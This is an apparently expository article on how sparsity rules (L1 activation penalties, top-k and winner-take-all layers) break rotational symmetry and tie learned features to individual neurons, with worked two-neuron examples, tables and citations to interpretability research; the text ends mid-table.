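# How top-k, winner-take-all and L1 activation penalties tie features to individual neurons

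## What it means for a network to have a preferred basis

Each layer of an artificial neural network produces a list of numbers, called its activations. A layer with 512 activations represents every input as a point in a 512-dimensional space. Each coordinate is a neuron, or hidden unit, and the coordinate system whose axes are the individual neurons is called the neuron basis. Infinitely many other coordinate systems can describe the same points. People who study trained networks often start with the neurons because those are the numbers a computer stores, but whether this is sensible depends on the network's design and training. Some designs include a sparsity rule, which keeps most neurons at or near zero on any given input. Such rules can tie what a network learns to its individual neurons.

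Features are the properties of the input that a network learns to represent, such as a curve in an image or the use of French in a text. The usual model of a feature is a direction in activation space. If two features have strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions w₁ and w₂, the activation vector is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used this model in *Toy Models of Superposition* but found "feature" hard to define. Counting any function of the input would make "cat plus car" a feature, while counting only properties people can understand would exclude others that a network might represent. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they called this slightly circular. This definition also assumes that features align with individual neurons once a network is large enough, which is part of what is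 in dispute.

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature and a polysemantic neuron to several unrelated ones. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron in an image network that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Such neurons are common in language models. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons.

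Superposition is one proposed explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, with some interference when several are active together. If features are rarely active, there is little interference overall. Neurons can also be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition.

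### Why the axes of a linear layer are arbitrary

Take a network with an input x, a hidden layer h = W₁x and an output y = W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. Let R be a rotation, that is, a change of coordinates that preserves all lengths and angles. Its transpose Rᵀ undoes it, so RᵀR is the identity. Now replace W₁ by RW₁ and W₂ by W₂Rᵀ. The hidden activations become Rh, and the output is

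(W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁)x = W₂W₁x,

exactly as before. Suppose that neuron 1 originally carried a feature a and neuron 2 a feature b. After a rotation by 45 degrees one neuron carries (a + b)/√2 and the other (a − b)/√2, up to sign and order. No test of inputs and outputs can tell the two networks apart, and a loss that depends only on the output gives training no reason to prefer either. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, does not help, because a rotation leaves that sum unchanged.

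The linear autoencoder is a standard example of a network without a preferred basis. It is trained to reconstruct data after passing it through a narrow linear layer. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) explains that training determines the hidden layer's subspace, the one that captures the most variance, but not the choice of axes within it. Two training runs can therefore find the same subspace but have neurons that correspond to entirely different directions in it.

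The same argument applies to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer reads from a running sum called the residual stream and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this reading and writing passes through linear maps, apart from some details of normalisation. One can therefore rotate the stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

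Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a trained model with a normalisation step that treats all directions alike, and the loss barely changed. Yet the coordinates of the stream were not interchangeable in practice. In a comparable model of 200 million parameters, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, each would be spread thinly over all the coordinates and no such outliers would appear. After ruling out several explanations, Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored, but they did not consider the question settled. Still, the outliers mean that training can favour some directions even when the network's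 function treats them all alike.

### What an elementwise function changes

Most hidden layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The rotation argument fails for these layers because rotating the values before the ReLU and rotating them back afterward can change the result. For example, the ReLU maps (1, −1) to (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

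In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes of coordinates the next layer can compensate for. With a linear layer, it can compensate for any invertible map, but with a ReLU layer, only for a reordering of the neurons combined with a positive rescaling of each. They tested this on a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy by transforming the values entering one ReLU layer, freezing the network up to that point and training the rest for another 50 epochs. A random rotation reduced accuracy significantly more than a random reordering with rescaling.

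A preferred basis comes more from applying a function to each coordinate separately than from the function being nonlinear. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared the ordinary tanh function, which squashes each coordinate separately, with a version that squashes the length of the whole vector and leaves its direction alone. The two agree along the neuron axes, but only the second commutes with every rotation. In autoencoders trained with the ordinary tanh, the representations tended to gather into discrete clusters organised around special directions, while with the rotation-symmetric version they stayed continuous. Bird also found preliminary signs that the clustering goes with higher reconstruction error, so a preferred basis may make reconstruction less accurate.

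A privileged basis is a basis that the architecture, the loss or the training procedure treats differently from its rotations. The 2021 transformer paper used the term more narrowly, for cases where something in the architecture encourages features to align with the axes, which adds a prediction about learning. Talukder and colleagues are stricter still, requiring axes that are unique, identifiable and aligned with the structure of the training objective. The first definition is the weakest, but it has the advantage that one can usually check whether it applies by inspecting the network and its training procedure, without examining individual neurons.

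### Creating a preferred basis and strengthening one

Sparsity rules privilege the neuron basis because they operate on neurons one at a time or compare them with each other. An L1 activation penalty increases the loss in proportion to the sum of the absolute values of a layer's activations. A top-k layer keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. A winner-take-all layer keeps only the strongest neuron active, or the strongest in each group.

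Once any of these rules is added to the linear hidden layer from before, the layer can no longer be rotated freely. The activation vector (1, 0) has an L1 penalty of 1, while the same vector rotated by 45 degrees has a penalty of about 1.41. A top-1 layer leaves (1, 0) unchanged but discards half the squared length of the rotated vector. Networks that used to be equivalent now differ in their loss or their output, so the rule has created a preferred basis where the architecture had none. The same is true of the residual stream, although Adam may already have given it a faint preferred basis.

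In a ReLU layer, the activation function already makes the neurons a preferred basis, so adding a sparsity rule such as top-k can only strengthen that preference. The same applies to a transformer's MLP layers, the blocks between attention layers that contain most of what people call its neurons, because they normally have an elementwise activation function too. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model with top-k sparsity in its MLP layers and reports highly monosemantic neurons. To attribute that result to the top-k rule, one needs to know how monosemantic the neurons of a similar model are without it.

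Individual neurons may be a better basis than their reputation suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary MLP neurons gave as sparse a description of a model's computation as the features that researchers extract with separate tools. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. This does not show that each neuron has a single meaning, but it does mean that MLP neurons can already give a sparse description without a sparsity rule, and the effect of adding one has to be measured against that baseline.

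The effect of a top-k rule, a winner-take-all rule or an L1 activation penalty is easier to isolate in a linear layer. Without the rule, and ignoring any effect of the optimizer, features would align with individual neurons only by coincidence. If they align when the rule is added, the rule probably caused it.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The statement that sparsity "gives a network meaningful neurons" contains three claims. The first is mathematical, that the sparsity rule breaks the rotational symmetry. The second is that the directions of the learned features align with the neuron axes, which is a property of the trained weights and can be true to varying degrees. The third is that each neuron has one meaning.

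Two neurons are enough to show the first claim holding while the second fails. Let a and b be independent features with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the hidden layer compute

h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a − b + 1).

The ReLU still acts on each neuron separately, but neither value entering it is ever negative, so it leaves both unchanged. The next layer can recover a as (h₁ + h₂ − 1)/2 and b as (h₁ − h₂ + 1)/2. Both features are stored perfectly, in perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons. Trained networks do avoid the ReLU's effect in this way. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden ReLU layer of a toy model a bias, an added constant like the 1 in h₂, training made the biases positive and moved the neurons into the range where they behave linearly. An L1 penalty would still favor the aligned arrangement over the tilted one. With feature directions of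 length 1, the activations sum to about 1.41 on average in the tilted arrangement and to 1 in the aligned one. Strengthening a basis can therefore matter a good deal, even though the ReLU has already broken the symmetry.

Sometimes the task favours directions that combine the input variables. The product xy equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a ReLU layer that computes it by approximating the two squares. Its neurons respond to x + y and x − y. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would call them polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. One could equally say that x + y and x − y are the real features, in which case the neurons do align with features. Whether features align with neurons always depends on what one counts as a feature.

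The second claim can hold while the third fails. For example, a linear hidden layer of two neurons under an L1 penalty can represent four non-negative features that rarely occur together, a, b, c and d, as h₁ = a − b and h₂ = c − d. Every feature lies exactly on a neuron axis, but each neuron represents two features. An output layer with ReLUs can read a from the positive part of h₁ and b from the negative part, and likewise c and d from h₂. It makes a mistake only when both features in a pair are active.

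The arrangement is plausible. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model kept the four most important as two opposite pairs. The hidden layer had no privileged basis, so the pairs could sit at any angle to the neuron axes. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the model stored all five as a pentagon. Two neurons have only four axis directions, counting positive and negative, so the five features could not all align with the axes.

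A neuron that responds to several things can still favour some of them more than a random direction would, so polysemantic neurons do not show that the axes are meaningless. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of 12 language models by matching axes between pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but the original axes had the higher correlation in every pair.

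### A rule in training and a rule in a dictionary

All of this concerns sparsity imposed while the network itself is being trained. The rule then shapes the network's own weights and acts on the neurons the network computes with. For example, *TopK Language Models* (2025) replaces the activation function in chosen layers with a top-k function during training.

More commonly, researchers train the network in the ordinary way, record its activations h, and fit a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to them. The autoencoder encodes h as a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and reconstructs h as a weighted sum of learned directions, which together form a dictionary. The L1 penalty or top-k rule acts on f rather than on h. Papers often call the entries of f "neurons" too. For instance, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) describes the L1 method as a penalty on neuron activations,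 meaning the autoencoder's neurons.

If we rotate the recorded activations from h to Rh, the autoencoder can undo the rotation in its encoder and reapply it to its dictionary, leaving f, the reconstruction error and the penalty unchanged. Its objective therefore does not depend on the neuron axes of the network under study. The sparsity rule ties features to the autoencoder's own hidden units, so the dictionary can be full of clean, single-meaning features even if none of them align with the network's neurons.

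## How an L1 penalty on activations favours the neuron axes

An L1 activation penalty leaves a network's architecture as it is and adds one term to the loss. If h(x) is the activation vector of the penalised layer on input x, training minimises

task loss + λ · average over inputs of (|h₁(x)| + |h₂(x)| + … + |hₙ(x)|),

where n is the number of neurons and λ sets the weight of the penalty against the task. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, used a loss of this form to train models of up to 2 billion parameters. They averaged the absolute activations over tokens, MLP neurons and layers, multiplied the result by a coefficient and added it to the usual loss for predicting the next token.

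The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of h, written ‖h‖₁. The L2 norm, ‖h‖₂, is the ordinary length of the vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### The symmetry of the L1 norm

Every rotation preserves length, so a penalty on ‖h‖₂ alone doesn't favour the neuron basis over any rotation of it. The L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, stays the same when neurons are reordered or their signs are flipped, but every other rotation changes it for some vectors.

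Suppose a rotation R preserves the L1 norm. It sends the j-th axis vector to the j-th column of R, so the squares of the entries in that column sum to 1, and so do their absolute values. No entry is larger than 1 in absolute value, so r² ≤ |r| for each entry r, with equality only when r is 0, 1 or −1. Since the two sums are equal, every entry must be one of these three numbers, and exactly one must be non-zero. R is invertible, so each row also has exactly one non-zero entry. R is therefore a signed permutation, a reordering of the axes combined with sign flips. *Sparse Approximate Factor Estimation for High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (2019) gives a version of this proof for a wider family of norms.

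*The p-norm of some matrices* (2022) covers all the norms that raise absolute values to a power p before adding them, and only p = 2, the L2 norm, allows symmetries other than signed permutations. The coordinatewise tanh that Bird studied commutes with the same group of signed permutations, so an L1 penalty on a linear layer leaves the same symmetries as a tanh there would.

The L1 norm of a vector of length 1 ranges from 1, if the vector lies along a neuron axis, to √n, if it is spread evenly over n neurons. For 512 neurons, the maximum is about 22.6 and a random direction has an L1 norm of about 18 on average, so nearly all directions incur a much larger penalty than the axes.

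### Two features, aligned or tilted

These figures are for one vector at a time. On a real input several features may be active together, and the penalty applies to their sum.

In a simple example, a linear layer of two neurons stores two features as perpendicular vectors of length 1. Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, and has strength 1 when on. The next layer can undo any rotation of these vectors, so only the penalty determines which rotation is preferred.

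If the features lie along the neuron axes, each adds 1 to the penalty whenever it is on, so the expected penalty is 2p. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, an input with one feature on has a penalty of √2. An input with both on gives the vector (2, 0)/√2, whose penalty is also √2 because the second neuron's two contributions cancel. The penalty is therefore √2 whenever at least one feature is on, which happens with probability p(2 − p), so the expected penalty is √2 p(2 − p).

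The aligned arrangement has the lower expected L1 penalty when 2p < √2 p(2 − p), which simplifies to p < 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Above that value, the tilted arrangement has the lower penalty because the features are often on together and it puts their sum on an axis.

For a rotation by any angle θ between 0 and 45 degrees, the same reasoning gives an expected penalty of

2p [cos θ + (1 − p) sin θ].

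This rises from θ = 0 to a peak at tan θ = 1 − p, then falls until θ = 45 degrees, and beyond 45 degrees the curve is a mirror image. The arrangements at 0 and 45 degrees are therefore both local minima for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

| Probability p | Penalty when aligned | Penalty at 45° | Peak between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.269 | 0.269, at 42° |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.061 | 1.118, at 27° |
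| 0.8 | 1.600 | 1.358 | 1.632, at 11° |

When features are sparse, the tilted minimum is very shallow. At p = 0.1, the penalty rises by only about 0.1% on the way to the aligned arrangement, then drops by a quarter. At p = 0.5, the aligned arrangement still has the lower penalty, but for a network that started near 45 degrees to reach it, the penalty would first have to rise by about 5%.

The penalty thus favours the true features only if the data are sparse. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) trained linear networks with one hidden layer on six dense factors, which were independent and uniformly distributed. A sparsity penalty on the activations did not separate the factors at any strength they tried. They explain that the points with a given L1 norm form a diamond with its corners on the neuron axes, while two uniform features fill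 a square. The square fits best inside the diamond when its corners point along the axes, which puts the features at 45 degrees to them. If both features range from −1 to 1, the average penalty is 1 when they are aligned with the axes and about 0.94 at 45 degrees.

They also trained an autoencoder on six categories, with exactly one present at a time. Here the L1 penalty did give the categories separate neurons.

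An L1 penalty can break the rotational symmetry of the hidden layer even when the data have no special directions for the neurons to match. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, trained small ReLU autoencoders on inputs with no preferred direction in the plane. With an L1 penalty, 11 of the 15 hidden neurons became inactive and the other four formed a right-angled cross, whose orientation differed from run to run. For an input of length 1 at angle θ to the cross, the four neurons' total activation is |cos θ| + |sin θ|. Its average over the circle is 4/π whatever the cross's orientation, so the penalty does not favour one orientation over another.

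### Thresholding, shrinkage and dead units

The slope of λ|h| is λ for any positive h, but the slope of λh² is 2λh, which shrinks to zero as h does. An L1 penalty therefore pushes small activations down as hard as large ones, while an L2 penalty acts mostly on large ones.

Suppose the task alone would set an activation to a, and moving it to h raises the loss by ½(h − a)². With a penalty of λ|h| added, the total loss is lowest at h = a − λ if a > λ, at h = a + λ if a < −λ, and at h = 0 otherwise. This rule is called soft thresholding. With λh² added instead, the minimum is at h = a/(1 + 2λ), which is zero only if a is zero. For λ = 1 and two neurons with a = (3, 0.5), the L1 penalty gives (2, 0), which lies on the first neuron's axis. The L2 penalty gives about (1, 0.17), which is shorter than the original vector but has the same direction.

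A network cannot set each activation freely, because it applies the same weights to every input. A ReLU layer can keep a neuron at zero over a whole range of inputs while letting it respond to others, which a linear layer cannot do. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) notes that a ReLU with a bias is the positive half of the soft-thresholding function, so the layer can learn its own thresholds.

The penalty also lowers the activations that survive by λ, an effect known as shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes it as a compromise. With the output weights fixed, reconstruction error is lowest at the full activation and the penalty is lowest at zero, so the optimum lies in between and is systematically too low. One can measure shrinkage by recording which units are active on each input, keeping that set fixed and re-optimising only their strengths.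 *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied this test to autoencoders fitted to a language model's activations. The strengths tended to rise in those trained with an L1 penalty but not in those with a top-k rule. In a later replication, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), re-optimising raised the L1 activations by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of the reconstruction gap, but it left the average strength in the top-k autoencoder unchanged.

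Dead neurons are more of a problem for alignment than shrinkage, because a feature that is too weak can still lie on an axis, but no feature can use the axis of a dead neuron. The penalty pushes a ReLU neuron's output towards zero whenever the neuron is active. If the task's gradient is too weak to keep the neuron active, its input can become negative on all the data. The neuron then always outputs zero and receives no gradient from the task or the penalty, so it usually stays dead unless changes in earlier layers revive it. Cetin and colleagues report preliminary results in which measures against dead neurons improved the performance of highly sparse language models.

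### The scaling escape

Rescaling the weights can also lower an L1 penalty without making the activations any sparser. If we multiply the weights and biases going into a linear or ReLU layer by a small positive number ε and divide the weights going out by ε, every activation shrinks by the factor ε, and so does the penalty. The network's output and task loss stay the same, the same activations are zero, and every feature points in the same direction as before.

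Without some limit on the weights, the network can repeat this indefinitely and bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero, whether the arrangement is aligned or tilted. Whittington and colleagues had to correct one of their theorems partly for this reason. The published version required only that the outgoing weights be finite. Under that condition no arrangement has the lowest activation penalty, because scaling any arrangement down always lowers its penalty. The corrected theorem fixes the total size of the outgoing weights.

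Weight decay sets a softer limit. Let A be the average L1 norm of the activations before rescaling, B and C the sums of squared weights going in and out, and μ the strength of the decay. Ignoring biases, the cost after rescaling by ε is

λεA + μ(ε²B + C/ε²).

The last term grows without bound as ε approaches zero, so the best scale is now finite. Rotating the hidden layer changes A but leaves B and C unchanged. At any given scale, the arrangement with the smaller A has the lower total penalty, so it also has the lower total when each arrangement is at its own best scale. With weight decay, the L1 penalty therefore still favours the arrangement with the smaller A.

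In deep networks this protection may be weaker. *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a network can shift the scale of its weights between layers without changing the function it computes, which dampens the effect of weight decay. If one layer makes up for activations that are 100 times smaller, its squared weights grow 10,000-fold. If ten successive ReLU layers split the scaling evenly, the squared weights of each would grow only about 2.5-fold.

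A stricter remedy is to fix the length of each neuron's outgoing weights, as *Saturating Auto-Encoders* suggests for the decoder of an autoencoder. Shrinking the activations then worsens the reconstruction, which raises the task loss.

Rescaling activations cannot make them zero, so a drop in the number of active neurons shows that a penalty has done more than shrink the activations. Cetin and colleagues trained with weight decay, and their model of 1.5 billion parameters averaged 911 active neurons out of 5,632 per layer without the penalty and fewer than 30 with it.

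### Other penalties on activations

People also put penalties other than L1 on activations, and these differ in which changes of coordinates leave their value unchanged. The table treats the layer as linear.

| Penalty | What it adds up or compares | Leaves it unchanged | Does scaling down lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | \|hᵢ\| | Signed permutations | Yes |
| Squared L2 | hᵢ² | All rotations | Yes |
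| Student-t | log(1 + hᵢ²) | Signed permutations | Yes |
| L1/L2 ratio | ‖h‖₁ / ‖h‖₂ | Signed permutations | No |
| KL to a target | Each neuron's average activation with a target ρ | Permutations, and rotations that keep the vector of averages in place | Only down to the target |

The squared L2 penalty is the only one in the table that is fully rotation-invariant, so in a linear layer it gives the neuron axes no advantage. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) cites an example of its use in practice, the 2017 language model AWD-LSTM, whose training penalised the squared length of the hidden state.

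An L2 penalty on activations can favour the neuron axes if activations must also be non-negative, because a rotation can make some of them negative. Suppose two independent features range from −a to a. If one neuron carries 0.8 of the first minus 0.6 of the second, and another carries 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second, each needs an added constant of 1.4a to stay non-negative. Two aligned neurons need only a each. The squares of the constants add up to 3.92a² in the mixed case and 2a² in the aligned one, so the L2 penalty favours alignment. When Whittington and colleagues combined non-negative activations, an L2 activation penalty and weight decay, their networks gave each of the six uniform factors its own neurons. Removing any one of the three brought the mixing back.

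The argument depends on both features sometimes reaching their extremes together. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out the exact condition in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. If the two features never take their lowest values at the same time, a mixed neuron needs a smaller constant, and mixing may then incur the lower penalty. In one of their datasets, removing a single data point was enough to change which arrangement had the lower penalty.

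They also extended the result to other norms. For any power above 1, splitting a mixed neuron into single-feature neurons lowers the activation penalty, provided the features' ranges are independent. For L1, the borderline case, they could guarantee only that splitting does not raise the penalty. In the earlier example, with a and b spread evenly between 0 and 1, the advantage of alignment comes from gathering each feature into one neuron. Splitting the two tilted neurons into four single-feature neurons leaves the average total activation at about 1.41, with each feature in two neurons, and merging each pair lowers the total to 1.

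This is the opposite of what the L1 penalty did to dense features in a linear layer, because of the constants that keep the neurons positive. A ReLU network can avoid those constants by representing a signed quantity u with a pair of neurons, ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u), whose difference is u. Whittington and colleagues use such pairs as a counterexample in their corrected paper. For two uniform features, a mixed code made of pairs has half the L2 penalty of the best code that is linear in the features. The squares of a pair's activations add up to u², so the L2 penalty of the pairs is the same at every rotation. Their absolute values add up to |u|, so the L1 penalty is the same as in a linear layer, and for dense uniform features it is again lowest at 45 degrees. Non-negativity therefore helps alignment only while the neurons stay in their linear range.

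Rescaling a vector doesn't change the ratio of its L1 norm to its L2 norm, so a network can't lower this ratio just by shrinking its activations. The ratio is 1 for a vector on an axis and √n for one spread evenly across n neurons. According to *DeepHoyer* (2019), gradient descent on the ratio turns a vector towards the nearest axis. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses a version of the ratio because ordinary sparsity norms cause trivial shrinkage and dead units. It computes the ratio for each unit across a batch of inputs, which encourages each unit to respond to few inputs rather than limiting how many units an input activates.

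Penalties with a target were common in early sparse autoencoders. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) remarks that few papers on these used L1, although it seemed the most natural choice. Several instead compared each neuron's average activation h̄, a number between 0 and 1, with a small target such as ρ = 0.05, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Up to a constant, the penalty for each neuron is

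−ρ log h̄ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − h̄).

This penalty is lowest when the average activation h̄ equals ρ and rises to infinity as h̄ approaches 0 or 1 (*A practical tutorial on autoencoders for nonlinear feature fusion*, 2018). A neuron that stops activating therefore incurs a large penalty, which discourages dead units.

The KL penalty is not rotation-invariant, but it depends only on each neuron's average activation. In a layer of three or more neurons, a continuous family of rotations keeps the vector of averages fixed and so leaves the penalty unchanged. A low average also does not guarantee sparse activity. A neuron can meet a target of 0.05 by being fully on for one input in twenty and off for the rest, or by having an activation of 0.05 on every input.

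## How top-k and winner-take-all layers favour the neuron axes

A top-k layer sets the number of active neurons, k, directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. This guarantees that only a few neurons are active on any one input, which a low average activation does not. The rule is also called k-winners-take-all, and the neurons it keeps are called winners.

### One training step

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the rule to an autoencoder that has one linear hidden layer and reuses the encoder's weights W in its decoder. One training step on an input x goes as follows.

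1. Compute the hidden values z = Wᵀx + b.
2. Rank them and note which k neurons have the largest values. Call this set Γ.
3. Set hᵢ = zᵢ for the neurons in Γ and hᵢ = 0 for all others.
4. Compute the reconstruction x̂ = Wh + b′ and the error ‖x − x̂‖².
5. Pass the gradient back through the neurons in Γ and set it to zero for the others.

With k = 2, for example, the values (0.2, 1.5, −0.7, 0.9) become (0, 1.5, 0, 0.9). If the gradient with respect to these outputs is (0.3, −0.1, 0.4, 0.2), the gradient with respect to the original values is (0, −0.1, 0, 0.2), so this input does not change the weights of the first and third neurons.

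The backward pass treats the choice of winners as fixed. This is correct for almost every input, because a small enough change in z doesn't change the ranking. But the gradient contains no information about whether the error would have been lower if a losing neuron had won.

For a fixed set of winners, a top-k layer is linear, so selecting the winners is its only nonlinearity. It acts like a ReLU layer whose threshold changes with the input to stay just below the k-th largest value. Unlike a ReLU, it can let a negative value through if fewer than k values are positive, but this rarely matters when k is small. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that the training curves were indistinguishable with and without a ReLU added to the top-k rule.

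### The symmetry of selection

Top-k commutes with permutations, so reordering the neurons before applying it gives the same result as reordering them afterwards. Exact ties are an exception, since implementations usually break them in favour of the neuron with the lower index. Flipping a neuron's sign can change which neurons are kept, so top-k does not commute with sign flips. For example, top-1 maps (3, 1) to (3, 0), but if we flip the first sign, it maps (−3, 1) to (0, 1) rather than (−3, 0).

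AbsTopK ranks by absolute value and keeps the signs, so it commutes with all signed permutations. No other rotation commutes with it as long as k is smaller than the number of neurons n. To see this, note that AbsTopK leaves a vector unchanged exactly when at most k of its entries are non-zero. If a rotation R commutes with the rule and h is such a vector, then

AbsTopK(Rh) = R AbsTopK(h) = Rh,

so Rh also has at most k non-zero entries. For k = 1, this means that R sends every axis to an axis. For larger k, R sends the space spanned by any k neurons to the space spanned by some k neurons. An axis is the overlap of all such spaces that contain it, so R must again send axes to axes, which makes it a signed permutation. AbsTopK thus has the same symmetries among rotations as the L1 norm.

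Godfrey and colleagues showed that when each neuron in a ReLU layer is rescaled by its own positive factor, the next layer can compensate. With a top-k layer it generally can't, because a neuron whose activation doubles may enter the top k on inputs where it was previously excluded. The selection is guaranteed to stay the same only if all the neurons are rescaled by the same positive factor.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive the rule from an optimisation problem. AbsTopK(z) is the closest vector to z among those with at most k non-zero entries. The squared distance between z and AbsTopK(z) is the sum of the squares of the discarded entries, which is a convenient measure of how much a top-k layer disfavours a given arrangement of features. Replacing the limit on non-zero entries with an L1 penalty would give soft thresholding.

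Whether to rank by signed or absolute value depends on the features. A feature that runs from negative to positive, such as sentiment, fits on one axis under AbsTopK, which ranks by absolute value, but needs two neurons under a top-k rule that passes only positive values. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on sparse autoencoders fitted to four language models, AbsTopK gave lower reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found higher error with AbsTopK on activations from a language model and a vision model, although AbsTopK made the learned dictionaries more stable.

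### Two features and one winner

The two-neuron example from the L1 section, in which independent features are each on with probability p, also applies to selection. Here AbsTopK keeps one of the two neurons, and the decoder undoes the rotation.

Suppose first that the features lie along the neuron axes. An input with one feature on passes through unchanged. An input with both on gives (1, 1), and the layer discards one entry, for a squared error of 1. Both features are on with probability p², so the expected error is p².

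Rotating both features by 45 degrees gives (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. An input with one feature on then has two entries of equal size, and discarding either gives an error of ½. If the first neuron wins such ties, its output is 0.71 whichever feature was on, so the decoder cannot distinguish the features. An input with both features on gives (√2, 0), which passes through unchanged. Exactly one feature is on with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected error is p(1 − p).

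The aligned arrangement has the lower error when p² < p(1 − p), which simplifies to p < ½. The L1 penalty has a similar limit, about 0.586, for the same reason.

Comparing only these two arrangements is misleading, though. For a rotation by any angle θ between 0 and 45 degrees, an input with one feature on has an error of sin²θ and an input with both has an error of 1 − sin 2θ. The expected error is

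p [1 − (1 − p) cos 2θ − p sin 2θ],

which is lowest when tan 2θ = p/(1 − p).

| Probability p | Error when aligned | Error at 45° | Lowest error, and its angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.009, at 3° |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.146, at 22.5° |
| 0.8 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.140, at 38° |

The best arrangement is never exactly aligned with the neuron axes, but it is very close when features are sparse. A slight tilt helps when both features are on, because it breaks the tie and moves some of the loser's strength into the winner.

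This tilt depends on the two features having exactly equal strengths. If their strengths are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 when they are on, the expected error becomes

p(1 − p)(1 − cos 2θ)/3 + (p²/6) [1 − sin² 2θ / (1 + sin 2θ)].

For every p up to ½, this is lowest at θ = 0 and rises steadily until θ = 45 degrees, so exact alignment is the best rotation. When p is above ½, some tilt is better.

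Unlike the L1 penalty, the top-1 error has no barrier between the two arrangements. When features are sparse, it keeps falling as the rotation moves from 45 degrees to the aligned or nearly aligned arrangement. This holds for a decoder tied to the rotation, but a decoder that learns its own weights could lower the error of either arrangement.

### How the preference fades as k grows

With two neurons and k = 2, the layer discards nothing, so every rotation is equally good. In a wider layer, the preference for the neuron axes weakens gradually as k approaches the width n. The layer keeps all of an input along one axis for any k of at least 1, so the preference for that axis over another direction depends on how much the layer discards from an input along the other direction. The following figures are for a wide layer under AbsTopK.

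| Share of neurons kept | Squared length lost, if spread evenly over all neurons | Squared length lost, for a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.05% |

A random direction loses less than an evenly spread one because its entries vary in size and the rule discards the smallest. A layer that keeps half of its neurons therefore strictly has a preferred basis, but a feature loses little by not aligning with it.

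Even when k is small, a top-k rule favours particular axes only if different inputs have different winners. If the same k neurons win on every input, the layer acts as a linear layer of width k, and one can rotate those neurons among themselves without changing the output, provided that they still win.

Sparse autoencoders have a related limit. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the dimension of the activations, because almost any set of that many directions can reconstruct them. In its experiments on GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions, removing a single hidden unit had more concentrated effects on the model's output as k rose, but the trend reversed at k = 512.

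### Variants and what each one compares

Researchers have applied winner-take-all selection across a whole layer, within small groups of neurons and across batches of inputs. Competitive learning used similar rules before deep learning, but the networks described here are trained by backpropagation. Most are small networks from 2013 to 2019 that were tested on simple datasets, so their accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest.

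| Rule | What competes | Rotations that commute with it | Active neurons per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | All neurons in the layer | Permutations | k |
| AbsTopK | All neurons, by absolute value | Signed permutations | k |
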